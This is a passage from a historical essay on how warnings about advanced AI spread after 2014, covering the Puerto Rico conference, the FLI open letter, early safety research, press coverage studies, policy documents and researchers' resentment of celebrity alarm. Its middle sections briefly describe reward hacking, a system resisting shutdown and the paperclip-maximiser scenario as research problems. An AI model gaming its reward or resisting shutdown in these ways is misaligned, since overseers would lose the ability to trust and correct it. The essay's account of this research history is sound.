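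Several signatories soon made clear that they did not share the celebrities' fears. Horvitz publicly played down the danger within weeks. In mid-2016 LeCun said he did not think AI would become an existential threat, in remarks that Jack Clark quoted in a newsletter on AI research. Etzioni surveyed AI researchers that year and argued that experts did not regard superintelligence as a threat to humanity. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Etzioni and Russell had both signed the letter less than two years earlier, but it did not address whether superintelligence was dangerous, so neither had to change his mind to take opposite sides.

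### What the participants remember

Nate Soares, who had taken over from Muehlhauser as MIRI's director, wrote the most enthusiastic account. He arrived in Puerto Rico expecting to defend the idea that superintelligent machines were a serious risk. Instead he found "a rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead" and a shared wish to work on them. He expected some people would look back on the conference as the birthplace of the field of AI alignment.

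MIRI's fundraiser was about to start, so Soares unsurprisingly made the most of it, but his claim is modest. He had expected to defend the idea that superintelligence could cause serious harm, whereas the consensus he reports was that there would be many challenges. Almost anyone in the room could have accepted that, including the lawyers who had come to discuss car crashes. His account of what people did next is more convincing. MIRI continued its conversations with DeepMind and the start-up Vicarious, and Russell and Selman agreed to become its research advisers. Rossi joined FLI's advisory board within a month, as Galef (2015) announced in *January 2015 Newsletter*. Academics risk more with their colleagues by advising a small and unusual institute than by signing a letter alongside thousands of others.

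Dewey was more restrained. He told the Oxford Martin School that the kind of work FHI had pushed for was receiving "greater attention and acceptance in the AI community". He credited Bostrom's book and research by the institute, his employer, and did not mention Hawking or Musk.

Tallinn's talk is more useful than either account, because he gave it at the conference and explained how he had been trying to persuade people. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had convinced him in 2009, in a four-hour conversation. Hardly anyone influential was listening to the argument, and Tallinn concluded that it needed a better reputation. People who judge arguments by their source would not accept this one from Yudkowsky, who belonged to neither industry nor academia, but they might accept it from Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. He persuaded Price, among others, and Price introduced him to Rees. Tallinn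 thought that Cambridge's name and CSER's distinguished advisers had made it very hard to dismiss the subject on reputation alone.

Tallinn presented the danger to programmers as an extreme version of a familiar problem: computers do exactly what people tell them to do, which is rarely what people wanted. In an example he borrowed from Russell, a self-driving car told to reach its destination as fast as possible delivers passengers covered in vomit, with police helicopters behind them. A speed limit wouldn't help much, because the car could still accelerate and brake violently. The system may push anything the goal leaves out to an extreme. Researchers could accept this argument without believing that superintelligence was near, and they could connect it to ordinary engineering much more easily than they could Musk's demon.

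Tallinn, who spoke in the same session as Musk, also asked both groups to change. He wanted the safety institutes to write code and build formal models, so that nobody could mistake their work for what he called "post-modernist babbling". He asked the AI researchers to stop using weak objections, such as that people have always predicted the end of the world. Reporters were eager to cover the subject, and he was willing to use their interest to attract capable people, but he warned against feeding public hysteria or damaging the trust between the two groups.

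People who were not invited saw attitudes change more slowly. A machine learning researcher who started a doctorate in these years and worked on AI safety has recalled that colleagues at first mocked the subject openly. Some dismissed even Russell as representing an older kind of AI that machine learning had replaced. By 2016 the mockery had mostly given way to politeness, which felt to the student like the tact people use with members of a cult. Strangers at conferences would hear that the student was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, call that cool and go back to their own research.

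This is one person's memory, about ten years old, and other laboratories may have been different. But it has an advantage over the accounts from MIRI and FLI, since the writer was disappointed and had no success to advertise. It also fits Tallinn's view in 2018 that the strangest thing one could say about AI in respectable company was that it might cause mass unemployment.

### From signatures to research

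The first workshop on ethics and safety at the main American AI conference was held in late January 2015, about three weeks after the FLI meeting in Puerto Rico. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales organised it. He must have started planning it before the FLI meeting, so the meeting probably did not prompt it. Soares and Tegmark both spoke at the workshop, and Russell addressed about 500 people at the conference on the long-term future of AI. In July, FLI had a booth at the International Conference on Machine Learning, where its staff talked to hundreds of researchers.

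The largest event of the year was a symposium in December at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference that drew almost 4,000 people. Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI who helped organise the symposium, described it in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015). Ng had once compared worrying about general AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and at the symposium he replaced Mars with Alpha Centauri. He argued that even the best forecasters can't see five years ahead, so longer predictions are useless. Murray Shanahan of Imperial College replied that someone who knows nothing about the world after five years can't rule out general AI in twenty. Ng also said that somebody should be working on long-term safety, even if the work didn't appeal to him.

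At the same symposium, DeepMind's Shane Legg recommended research on keeping a system's goals stable, making it possible to interrupt a system, and containing it while people test it. Legg thought the danger was not as close as the media usually suggested, but that the research problems deserved more people and money. This position let him take safety seriously while keeping his distance from the coverage that the celebrities had attracted.

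The symposium *Algorithms Among Us* (2015) had a defensive purpose. In the announcement, its organisers told machine learning researchers to engage with public debate "so as not to become the victim of it", and gave genetic engineering as an example of a field that had suffered. *Notes on the Safety in Artificial Intelligence conference*, an attendee's account of another meeting, describes a similar attitude. Most of those present did not expect a superintelligence to cause a catastrophe. They wanted to prevent accidents because accidents are bad in themselves, but also because one might frighten the public and cost the field its funding.

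In June 2016, six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which gave machine learning researchers a list of things to work on. The authors were Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané. They explained five problems with the example of a cleaning robot:

- It might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room, since nobody told it to care about vases (negative side effects).
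- It might cover up a mess instead of cleaning it, if its reward depends on not seeing any mess (reward hacking).
- It can't ask its owner about every object it finds, so it has to learn from a little feedback what to throw away (scalable oversight).
- It should try out new ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration).
- It might learn its job in an office and then behave dangerously on a factory floor (distributional shift).

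"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" acknowledged that public discussion had concentrated on superintelligence, but argued that accidents could be discussed usefully without such extreme scenarios, which could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. Yet Bostrom's central worry, a capable system with a slightly wrong goal, is recognisable in the paper's first two problems, negative side effects and reward hacking. Christiano and Steinhardt had both attended the FLI meeting in Puerto Rico, and Amodei had helped to assess applications for Musk's grants. The people who gave the subject its most acceptable form were therefore close to the meeting and its money, but their presentation owed little to Musk's or Hawking's warnings.

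In *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, Krakovna (2016) picked out six papers on long-term safety from that year's conference. Two were in the main programme and four were at workshops, including three at Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild. Four of the six were about learning what people want. In standard reinforcement learning, a system learns to earn a reward that its designers have specified. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system watches what people do and infers what they are trying to achieve. In the paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues, the person can also teach the system. For example, the person shows a robot how to make coffee, perhaps more slowly or clearly than usual, and the robot treats the demonstration as a lesson about the goal.

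Bostrom expected most systems to resist being switched off, but Slate Star Codex explains that a system that knows it is unsure what people want may allow it, since a person reaching for the switch probably knows something the system doesn't. Another paper, by Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell and Russell, examined how rewarding obedience in such a system can go wrong. Russell's group, at the centre of academic AI, was producing technical answers to the problem in Bostrom's book.

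The numbers were still small. Almost 6,000 people attended NIPS in 2016, and Krakovna wished for more variety among the safety papers. Russell or FHI's Stuart Armstrong, who had both been in Puerto Rico, co-wrote three of the six papers she selected. Her selection is not a complete count, but it suggests that the research came largely from people who were already concerned and from their students and colleagues. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun did not redirect their research after signing the letter. Hinton and Bengio did make the danger one of their main concerns in 2023, after large language models changed their view of how soon it might arrive.

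### Famous names or persuasive colleagues

Famous people may have brought about the new tolerance by making the subject respectable, or respected AI researchers may have done so in spite of them. HuffPost's *The AI Wars* (2015) favours the first explanation. It reports that few AI researchers were worried at the start of 2015, but that this changed quickly as leading figures in science and technology warned of great harm. The order of events doesn't support this very well, because Musk's tweet, his remark about the demon and Hawking's BBC interview all came in 2014. By HuffPost's own account, then, most researchers had heard these warnings and remained unworried.

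Tallinn's story is better evidence that reputation matters, since he describes lending his own to an argument and seeing it influence Price. But Price was a philosopher, and he was impressed that a practical software man took the risk seriously. It is not clear that fame in physics or rocketry would have impressed him in the same way. With AI companies, Tallinn used a different method. He approached DeepMind's Demis Hassabis after a talk in early 2011, then invested in the company and joined its board so that he could discuss safety with the people there. One of them, Legg, had already written his doctorate on theoretical models of superintelligent machines, according to the participants' biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015). Tallinn said in Puerto Rico that DeepMind had been instrumental in organising the conference. His connection with the company was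 about three years old when Hawking and his co-authors published their article, so it did not depend on any of the celebrity warnings.

Progress in AI was also making the question harder to avoid. In January 2015, *The future of artificial intelligence*, a post from the Cambridge research centre CRASSH, attributed researchers' decision to sign the letter at that moment to sudden improvements in image recognition, speech recognition and robotics. Deep learning and related methods had produced these improvements, and effects on society that had seemed distant now looked pressing. Researchers could see the progress in their own work, whatever they thought of Musk.

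The case that celebrities helped is strongest where researchers acted out of concern for their public image. The NIPS organisers wanted their field to join a debate that Hawking and Musk had done a lot to amplify. This probably drew some sceptics into the discussion, although the organisers' announcement emphasised privacy, military robots, jobs and liability, not loss of control. The celebrities' warnings may also have made the letter look moderate by comparison and so easier to sign, though none of the signatories seems to have given this as a reason.

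Slate Star Codex describes another way a conference can change what people are willing to say. If many researchers privately think a subject is worth studying but each expects the others to laugh, they need to see one another applaud it. The Asilomar meeting created a shared belief that everyone valued alignment research, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". Prestigious speakers help with this only if the audience fears their opinion. For a young machine learning researcher in 2015, that meant a future employer or the reviewer of the next paper. Russell, Dietterich and the founders of DeepMind could therefore reassure such a researcher in a way that Hawking and Musk mostly could not.

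## Attention from the press and governments

Hawking and Musk impressed reporters and politicians more easily than they impressed young machine learning researchers. By the end of 2015 the Washington Post and the New Yorker had both run long articles about the danger of advanced AI, and a year later official bodies in Britain, the European Union and the United States had published reports on AI. Some of this attention would have come anyway, because AI was improving quickly. The attention also had a drawback, because anyone who read only the headlines would have learned very little about the problem Bostrom and Russell had in mind.

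### How the warnings became news

Joel Achenbach described how the subject spread in a December 2015 Washington Post feature, excerpted in The Week as *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines*. He considered the spread "as much a story about media relations as it is about technological change" and gave Tegmark most of the credit. In April 2014, 33 people met at Tegmark's home to discuss existential threats from technology and decided to form FLI. Tegmark persuaded well-known people to lend their names, including the actors Morgan Freeman and Alan Alda. He also recruited Hawking, Russell and Wilczek to co-write the spring article with him. CNBC's headline was "Artificial intelligence could end mankind: Hawking", which Achenbach said "got everyone's attention".

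CNBC's headline, like The Independent's, left out Russell. The authors had called AI "potentially the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity", and the headline mentioned only the worst. It wasn't false, because the authors did think that AI could end mankind. Hawking repeated the point to the BBC that December.

Coverage then grew. In FLI's newsletter for January 2015, Galef named 15 outlets that had reported on the open letter, including the BBC, the Financial Times and Industry Week, and six that had reported on Musk's gift. Few calls for more research get that much coverage, and the obvious explanation is that Hawking and Musk signed this one. In November, The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) profiled Bostrom, whose book had become a best-seller the year before. By then he was travelling abroad nearly every month to give talks, including at Google's headquarters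 and to a presidential commission in Washington.

Articles of this length could explain the argument itself. Achenbach described Bostrom's example of a machine programmed to make paper clips, which becomes superintelligent without acquiring human values and eventually turns everything on Earth, including people, into paper clips. Ordering the machine never to harm a human might not help, because it could decide that the surest way to obey was to stop any humans from being born. If told to make people smile, it might put electrodes in their faces. These machines fail in the same way as the self-driving car in Tallinn's talk.

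Achenbach also reported that most full-time AI researchers considered the fears premature. Daniela Rus, who directed MIT's main AI laboratory, told him that the prospect of runaway machine intelligence "rarely comes up." Her colleague Boris Katz was more worried about "superstupid" programs that people trust with too much power. Achenbach's own example was the stock market crash of 2010, when automated trading helped push the Dow Jones index down by almost 1,000 points within minutes.

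FLI was pleased with the feature. Conn (2015), in *Who's In Control?*, called it balanced but complained that the press often overlooked equally timely questions, such as how much damage a simple error in an algorithm could do today. The complaint is slightly odd from an organisation that had recruited Hawking and Musk, whose best-known remarks were about the most extreme danger. It suggests that FLI could attract reporters' interest but could not choose which questions they covered.

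### Thirty years of the New York Times

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) has the most useful measurements of coverage, since anecdotes about headlines can't show whether it changed. Ethan Fast was a researcher at Stanford, and Eric Horvitz was the Microsoft scientist who had played down the danger shortly before Gates said he was concerned.

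"Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence" draws on every article that the New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than three million. It analyses the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated each paragraph on five-point scales for how closely it related to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was. They also marked any hopes or concerns it expressed from a fixed list, such as better healthcare, lost jobs and loss of control. The labelling cost $3,825.

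The workers agreed 97% of the time on whether a paragraph had anything to do with AI, but only 70% of the time on whether it was optimistic or pessimistic. To decide how many of the three workers needed to agree on a specific hope or concern, Fast and Horvitz checked the paragraphs themselves for one concern, military uses of AI, and compared different rules. When one worker's vote was enough, 81% of the labels were correct. Requiring two votes made all the labels correct but missed 41% of the genuine cases. Many of the concerns were rare, so they accepted a single vote despite the false labels.

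The share of articles that mentioned AI fell after 1987, at the start of an "AI winter", when funding collapsed because researchers had promised too much. It reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Over the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one, and both kinds multiplied after 2009. The share of AI articles that expressed fears of losing control of AI rose to more than three times its level in the 1980s. Worries about jobs and hopes for healthcare also increased sharply.

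One newspaper may not reflect what the public thinks, so Fast and Horvitz used their labelled paragraphs to train a program to recognise fears of losing control. They ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. The program was right about 80% of the time in a sample they checked by hand. The trend on Reddit resembled the one in the newspaper.

The tripling is weak evidence that the celebrities changed public discussion of AI, because coverage took off in late 2009, more than four years before Hawking and his co-authors published their article. Fast and Horvitz don't claim to know the cause, but they note that the rise followed the revival of neural networks and a front-page New York Times story about a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar. The meeting was part of a study of AI's long-term future that Horvitz and Selman had led, so Horvitz had some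 reason to think it important. The story reported that computer scientists were debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control, so AI researchers had put the subject on the front page five years before any celebrity warned about it.

The numbers are also very small, with loss of control coming up only 231 times in thirty years, or fewer than eight times a year on average. If the labels for it were as accurate as those for military uses, about 190 of those mentions were genuine. With so few mentions, a handful of articles about Musk could have raised the figure noticeably, and so could a film such as *Ex Machina*. It came out in 2015, and Fast and Horvitz give it as an example of a story about losing control.

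Some of the late increase probably came from the celebrities. Fast and Horvitz quote a 2015 article about the problems that "lead people like Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking to worry". But they did not count how many articles named either man, and their data end less than a year and a half after Gates's remarks. Counting those articles would be fairly easy and would give much better evidence about the celebrities' influence than the long-term trend does.

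### Hawking in the policy documents

In *Exploring expanding expertise* (2018), Vassilis Galanos, a sociologist of technology, traced the effect of celebrities' public warnings from 2014 to 2018 on policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos calls people like Hawking and Musk "expanding experts" because they were undoubtedly experts in their own fields but had begun to speak with authority about AI, where their knowledge was questionable. Galanos found few AI experts in these debates and recommended that policymakers include them.

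In October 2016, a committee of the House of Commons, a department of the European Parliament and a committee of the White House's science and technology council each published a document on AI that called for close attention to its ethical and legal implications. According to Galanos's doctoral thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the writers of all three documents had consulted very few AI specialists and were visibly influenced by prestigious commentators with little or no expertise in AI. Hawking's name appeared often in that year's proposals for regulating AI and robots.

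An official who quotes Hawking has heard of him and thinks his name will impress readers, but he may not have influenced the report's conclusions. The celebrities would deserve more credit if a committee had opened an inquiry because of their warnings, and more still if it had recommended something it would otherwise have left out. Showing either would require meeting minutes, drafts or interviews with the officials, because comparing published documents isn't enough.

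The three documents suggest that the celebrities' influence was limited. The documents discussed AI getting out of control, but they also covered human rights and whether robots should have legal personhood, which were hardly Hawking's or Musk's main concerns. Their priorities also differed. The American document mostly recommended close cooperation between researchers and private companies. The European one recommended early regulation and new advisory bodies, and the British one recommended coordinating regulation with industrial development. If the warnings had determined what governments thought about AI, the three documents would probably have had more in common.

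Cath and colleagues, whom Galanos cites, thought the three governments' reports appeared in the same month because each government was responding independently to the revival of AI. Galanos suspected a hidden common cause. Famous people's warnings could have been part of that cause, but officials could also read about self-driving cars and speech recognition in the newspapers.

The absence of specialists also has more than one possible explanation. Galanos uses "specialists" to mean people who do the technical work of building AI, so a committee could hear from lawyers, economists and philosophers of technology and still seem short of experts. The specialists may also have preferred to stay away. Galanos interviewed 25 of them in Britain, mostly between 2017 and 2019. They acknowledged that specialists had little part in making policy about their work but showed little desire to change this.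 Hawking and Musk may therefore have filled a gap that AI researchers left, rather than keeping them out.

Galanos is not a neutral observer. In the summary of a talk, *AI hype and experts*, Galanos (2019) promises to explain why Bostrom's book is "based on suspicious data in terms of expertise". Anyone can check the finding about who appears in the documents, so this doesn't undermine it, but it is a reason for caution about inferring an effect on policy from a famous name in a document.

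The celebrities' prominence did not last. Galanos notes that later bodies consulted more experts, including a House of Lords committee that reported in 2018 and an expert group set up by the European Union. Canada published the first national AI strategy in 2017, and 30 countries had followed by December 2020. In 2021 the European Commission proposed a law that sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. Galanos concludes that by then governments saw AI as a narrow technical field with little or no connection to the old ambition of replicating human intelligence. So if Hawking and Musk helped get AI onto the agenda, governments spent the following years mostly on issues other than the danger they had described.

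Galanos also suggests that the celebrities' frightening statements may have done harm by advertising how powerful AI was becoming. Marketing researchers have found that bad publicity can increase sales of a little-known product because more people learn that it exists. If the warnings persuaded investors or ministers to fund AI, the celebrities sped up the development they feared. But the comparison with marketing is only an analogy, and Galanos does not identify any investor or minister who reacted this way. Companies already had strong commercial reasons to spend money on AI.

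Hawking was nevertheless still being quoted in Parliament some years after his death in 2018. When Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights held a hearing on AI, the opening speaker quoted "the late Stephen Hawking", wondered whether to face the future with "apocalyptic apprehension", and then asked two expert witnesses for an answer. The committee used Hawking to introduce the question but turned to others for the details, much as the National Science Foundation had turned to Russell after the open letter.

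### The open letter in the headlines

The open letter is a good test of how the press treated the subject because its text was public, short and mild. Its strongest word for danger was "pitfalls". According to Popular Science, news outlets turned this into a call to protect humanity from machines and to rein in AI research. It mainly cited headlines from CNET and BBC News, and called the BBC's a "falsehood". The claim about reining in research was certainly wrong, because the signatories wanted more AI research, with more of it about safety.

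Popular Science blamed the way reporters worked. Neither CNET nor the BBC had quoted anyone who helped write the letter or the list of research topics. Instead, they had filled out their stories with earlier remarks by Musk and Hawking, which was quick and seemed to provide context. The two men had become, in the magazine's words, "the collective voice of AI panic".

People who had worked on the letter were dismayed by the press coverage. Selman said the letter was meant to calm the hysteria and draw attention to nearer problems, such as a mortgage company whose software might break the law by digging too deeply into an applicant's data. He complained that the popular press always chose the extreme angle of AI taking over, which was "not that big of a worry for us". He thought a few people could study superintelligence, much as a few physicists calculate the effects of some cosmic disaster.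 Krakovna was alarmed that reporters had written almost exclusively about superintelligence. She had hoped the letter would show that AI researchers were responsible people.

Popular Science presented FLI as feeling no particular urgency about superintelligence, but had to correct its account almost immediately. Musk then announced his $10 million gift and said in a video that human civilisation might not recover from some of the possible outcomes. In an update, the writer admitted to having underplayed FLI's interest in immediate action on superintelligence, or perhaps having underestimated how panicked Musk was.

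The update makes it harder to decide who misled the public. The headlines misreported what the letter asked for, but they came close to describing what worried some of the people behind it. Tegmark and Tallinn had founded FLI because of existential risk, and the list of research topics had a section on superintelligence. A reporter who saw Musk's name on the letter and remembered his remarks at MIT three months earlier could reasonably suspect that similar fears lay behind it. The mistake was to attribute Musk's fears to everyone else who had signed.

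Without Hawking and Musk, there would have been fewer headlines, but they would probably have been more accurate, because reporters would have had no frightening quotations to use. FLI could not easily have had the publicity without the distortion, since both came from the two men's signatures. But it could have made the distortion less likely by arranging for reporters to talk to Selman or Russell before writing their stories. Both Selman and Krakovna were willing to talk to Popular Science within the week.

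Part of the problem was a decline in specialist reporting, which had nothing to do with celebrities. J. Scott Brennen, lead author of a British study summarised in the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, pointed out that news organisations had been cutting specialist journalism, including science and technology coverage. A general reporter with little time tends to turn to a familiar name on any technical subject.

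### Was the coverage mostly negative?

Many people working in AI came to believe the press was against them. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon, called the coverage "sensationalised crap", and others in the industry complained about an obsession with killer robots. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports both complaints, but finds more support in social science research for the opposite view, that journalists are often too uncritical of AI.

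Fast and Horvitz found many more optimistic articles about AI than pessimistic ones. A study of two newspapers led by Cools, a media researcher, also found more optimism than pessimism over time, and found that the pessimistic articles paid more attention to ethical dilemmas. In a British study, industry and its spokespeople dominated the coverage. Brennen thought that news outlets were amplifying companies' self-interested claims and presenting AI as a solution to all kinds of problems.

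*From Skynet to Siri* (2018), a small study of three major newspapers and a cable news network, examined the frames in their coverage of AI, meaning the storylines that convey what an issue is about. Most of the stories were positive, but one of the two most common frames was Pandora's box or Frankenstein's monster, in which scientists release something they cannot control. The other was social progress.

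Researchers and content analysts may have come away with such different impressions because the content analyses averaged over all AI stories, including those about new phones, medical programs and self-driving cars. That average can be positive even if nearly every article about superintelligence is frightening, and a researcher is more likely to remember a picture of the Terminator than a report on better speech recognition. The studies are good evidence against the claim that Hawking and Musk turned the press against AI in general. They don't show whether the two men made coverage of AI safety more lurid, because none of the studies separates articles that quote a celebrity from the rest.

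The tone has changed again since then. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) examined three leading American newspapers and found mostly cautious reporting that focused more on everyday uses and present effects than on speculation about the future. Articles were more positive when only an AI tool's developers or sellers discussed it. Who gets quoted therefore matters, and companies are quoted about AI far more often than Hawking was.

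### Publicity and science fiction

Musk referred to science fiction when he discussed the dangers of AI. According to Vice's *Elon Musk Calling Artificial Intelligence a ‘Demon’ Could Actually Hurt Research*, he called HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a "puppy dog" compared with future AI. He had also said he was involved in DeepMind to watch for something like the events of *The Terminator*. Selmer Bringsjord, who ran an AI laboratory at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, told Vice that such fears seemed to him "more like science fiction", as if people expected aliens three times smarter than humans to arrive.

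Editors strengthened the association. Tegmark was concerned about how capable a system might become, whether or not it had a body, but Scientific American titled a collection of his remarks *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover* and put a picture of a robot arm at the top. The caption quotes Musk, not Tegmark, on "the biggest existential threat".

The association between AI and science fiction was much older than the celebrity warnings. British tabloids had made Terminator jokes about CSER in 2012. In the New York Times, the link between AI articles and the keyword "science fiction" was strongest in the early 1990s. Fast and Horvitz did find that articles mentioned AI in fiction more often over time, and "doomsday" was among the keywords most closely linked to AI between 2010 and 2015, though it may have appeared in as few as two AI articles. Musk was using images that his audience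 already had, and reporters in 2014 could have thought of killer robots without him.

A later British survey, reported in *Scary Robots* by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, gives some idea of what the public had absorbed. The survey questioned a representative sample of 1,078 adults, and 622 answered when asked to describe AI to a friend. A quarter of these mentioned robots, and 42% gave a plausible description of computers that think, learn or make decisions. Only 14 mentioned fiction, and only two of those named *The Terminator*.

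The survey also presented eight common ideas about what AI might do. These were the four that people knew best:

| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Felt concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Make everyday life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Become more powerful than humans | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Strengthen the military | 30% | 34% | 42% |

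Nearly half the respondents had heard that AI might become more powerful than humans, and almost twice as many thought this likely as thought it unlikely. That should encourage anyone who wanted the public to take the possibility seriously. How much Hawking and Musk contributed is impossible to say, because nobody had asked the same questions before 2014. Respondents could have picked up the idea from the news, a film or a friend. Even with this concern, 62% felt unable to influence how AI developed.

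Cave and colleagues argued that people who imagine AI with a body may fear machines with guns and overlook real problems such as biased algorithms. Imagining a body would also mislead people about superintelligence, because Bostrom's paper clip machine would be just as dangerous if it looked nothing like a robot soldier.

Even so, the publicity probably helped the field more than the association with science fiction hurt it, at least among ordinary readers. Without the celebrities, the association would still have existed, but articles as long as Achenbach's would have been much less likely. Unfriendly coverage could be useful too. Vice's article attacked Musk throughout, but it quoted Dewey, then at FHI, who carefully explained that the case for an intelligence explosion rested on plausible arguments, not rigorous calculation. In the same article, Bringsjord argued for paying engineers to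 revive formal verification instead of setting up oversight committees. FLI soon listed formal verification among the topics for Musk's grants.

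## Resentment among machine learning researchers

Bengio signed FLI's open letter in 2015, so he was not against research on AI safety, but he objected to how famous people were talking about AI. Around the time the letter came out, he told a journalist that people in his field were worried about "the fear-mongering that is happening". He said it was confusing the public and might drive away investors and students. He also feared violence, because some "crazy people" believed the claims of extreme danger and "might take people like us as targets".

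Popular Science published these remarks in March 2015 in *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, an article about Musk and Hawking. Few researchers were as specific as Bengio about how the warnings might harm them, but most of the harms he listed were predictions. The article mentions no investor who had backed out or student who had chosen another subject. Its writer also wanted to reassure readers, and concluded that the field's most urgent problem was its image. Dileep George, a co-founder of Vicarious, told the magazine that researchers had "an obligation to educate the public about the difference between Hollywood and reality".

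The researchers who disliked the warnings had different reasons. Some said that Musk, Hawking and Gates did not know enough about AI. Others said that the danger was too far away to deserve much attention. Bengio objected to the tone, saying that frightening people would do damage whatever the truth about superintelligence. Answering one of these complaints would not answer the others. Russell had ample expertise, but his warnings could still have been premature, and even a correct and timely warning could scare off students.

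### Memories of the AI winters

In early 2015, some people in AI worried about funding from investors, even though as many as 170 start-ups were working on AI and Facebook had just hired some of the field's best-known researchers for a new laboratory. The field had lost its funding before, and researchers blamed exaggeration for the loss.

According to Scientific American's *Springtime for AI*, early programs for helping doctors with diagnoses and early networks for recognising photographs failed to live up to their hype because the algorithms were too crude and had too little data and computing power. By the mid-2000s hardly any scientists still hoped to build a machine with human-level intelligence, and even the term "AI" no longer sounded like serious science. Galanos puts the two main AI winters in the mid-1970s and the early 1990s, though historians disagree about the dates. Bengio started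 his research career in 1986, and LeCun developed his best-known type of neural network in 1989, so both worked through the second winter.

In a 2015 interview with the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, LeCun said his least favorite description of deep learning was that it works just like the brain. *Brains, real and metaphorical* quotes him as saying that this gave it an "aura of magic". He warned that such hype leads funding agencies, customers and investors to believe that researchers are about to build something as powerful as a brain. When the researchers fail to deliver it, the money goes elsewhere. LeCun thought this could easily start another "winter cycle".

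A warning about superintelligence could feed the same cycle, since it also leads people to expect extremely powerful AI soon. To a researcher who remembered the 1990s, Musk's talk of a demon and a salesman's talk of an electronic brain were the same mistake. But the history fits the salesman much better, because the earlier winters came after researchers failed to deliver what they had promised their funders. Hawking and Gates did not promise anybody a product. An investor who bought shares in a speech recognition company in 2015 would probably not have sold them in 2018 because superintelligence had not appeared.

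The winters may also have been milder than researchers remember. Galanos argues that work continued through them, often under other names. In the 1980s a British government programme funded AI research under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems" because AI still had a bad reputation. Researchers hated the name, one of them recalled, "but we still took the money". Another specialist, who took a master's degree in AI in the early 1990s, hadn't noticed a winter. A third, who could choose the title of her master's degree in 2000, avoided "artificial intelligence" because it sounded old-fashioned.

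### What British specialists said about hype

The best evidence on how ordinary researchers felt comes from Galanos's 25 interviews with AI specialists in Britain. The specialists said hype could harm their research, because people might expect or fear more than researchers could deliver. Many also admitted they often had to exaggerate slightly to convince investors and win funding.

One roboticist, whom Galanos gives the pseudonym Dalia Virtualia, described how researchers come to overpromise. A psychologist she worked with wanted to use a small desktop robot with autistic children. She and her colleagues told him not to promise that the robot would understand speech, because most speech recognition systems couldn't handle children's voices. The reviewers, who were social scientists, would not approve the proposal without that promise. "We tend to get asked to overpromise, we can't help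 it," she said. An engineer complained that reviewers now rejected proposals for "traditional machine learning" because they did not mention AI.

Some of the specialists defended exaggeration. One who had worked in the field since the 1980s thought AI's founders had made their bold predictions as "motivational statements", to make other people want to join in. He worried that politicians would mistake similar statements about deep learning for forecasts and later feel cheated. Another saw a risk of a new AI winter because people in every industry expected AI to solve their problems and were "almost betting on it".

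None of the 14 specialists quoted on promises and hype names Hawking or Musk. They mostly blamed reviewers, companies, the press and one another. The closest to a complaint about either man is Virtualia's remark that a useful household robot was ambitious enough for her "without having visions of robots taking over the world". Galanos discusses both men, and in a table of attitudes to AI puts Hawking's "dystopian visions" beside the 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill, which many British researchers blame for the first AI winter, but these are Galanos's own judgements.

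The interviews took place two to five years after the warnings, so some of the anger may have faded. Galanos also asked mainly about promises and AI winters, and chose to quote people with at least 20 years' experience more than younger ones, which probably makes the fear of another winter look more common than it was. Still, if Hawking and Musk had seriously damaged these researchers' work, at least a few of the researchers would probably have mentioned it.

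Resentment may also have varied between branches of the field. Galanos's *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk* describes researchers in symbolic AI, which relies on explicit rules and logic, as especially wary of another AI winter and often critical of talk about existential risk. Neural network researchers had for years avoided calling their work AI, partly because they feared unrealistic expectations. Bengio and LeCun worked on neural networks, the branch that was attracting the money in 2015 and had the most to lose.

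### Investors and students kept coming

Bengio's fears about investors are fairly easy to check. The consulting firm McKinsey estimated that venture capital and private equity firms put between $5 billion and $8 billion into AI in 2016, more than triple the 2013 amount. Companies such as Google and Baidu spent another $20 billion to $30 billion. One of Galanos's interviewees struggled to interest wealthy investors in an AI-run fund in 2007 and 2008. A decade later, he said, anyone with AI in a business plan could get money "at the drop of a hat", though he admitted to overstating it a little.

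Students kept coming too. "We get lots of students and lots of interest," a specialist in language technology told Galanos. Attendance at NIPS roughly doubled between 2015 and 2017, when one participant put it at about 8,000. Ng said in March 2017 that talent was the scarcest resource in AI (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017), but he was talking about companies competing for staff, as one would expect in a boom.

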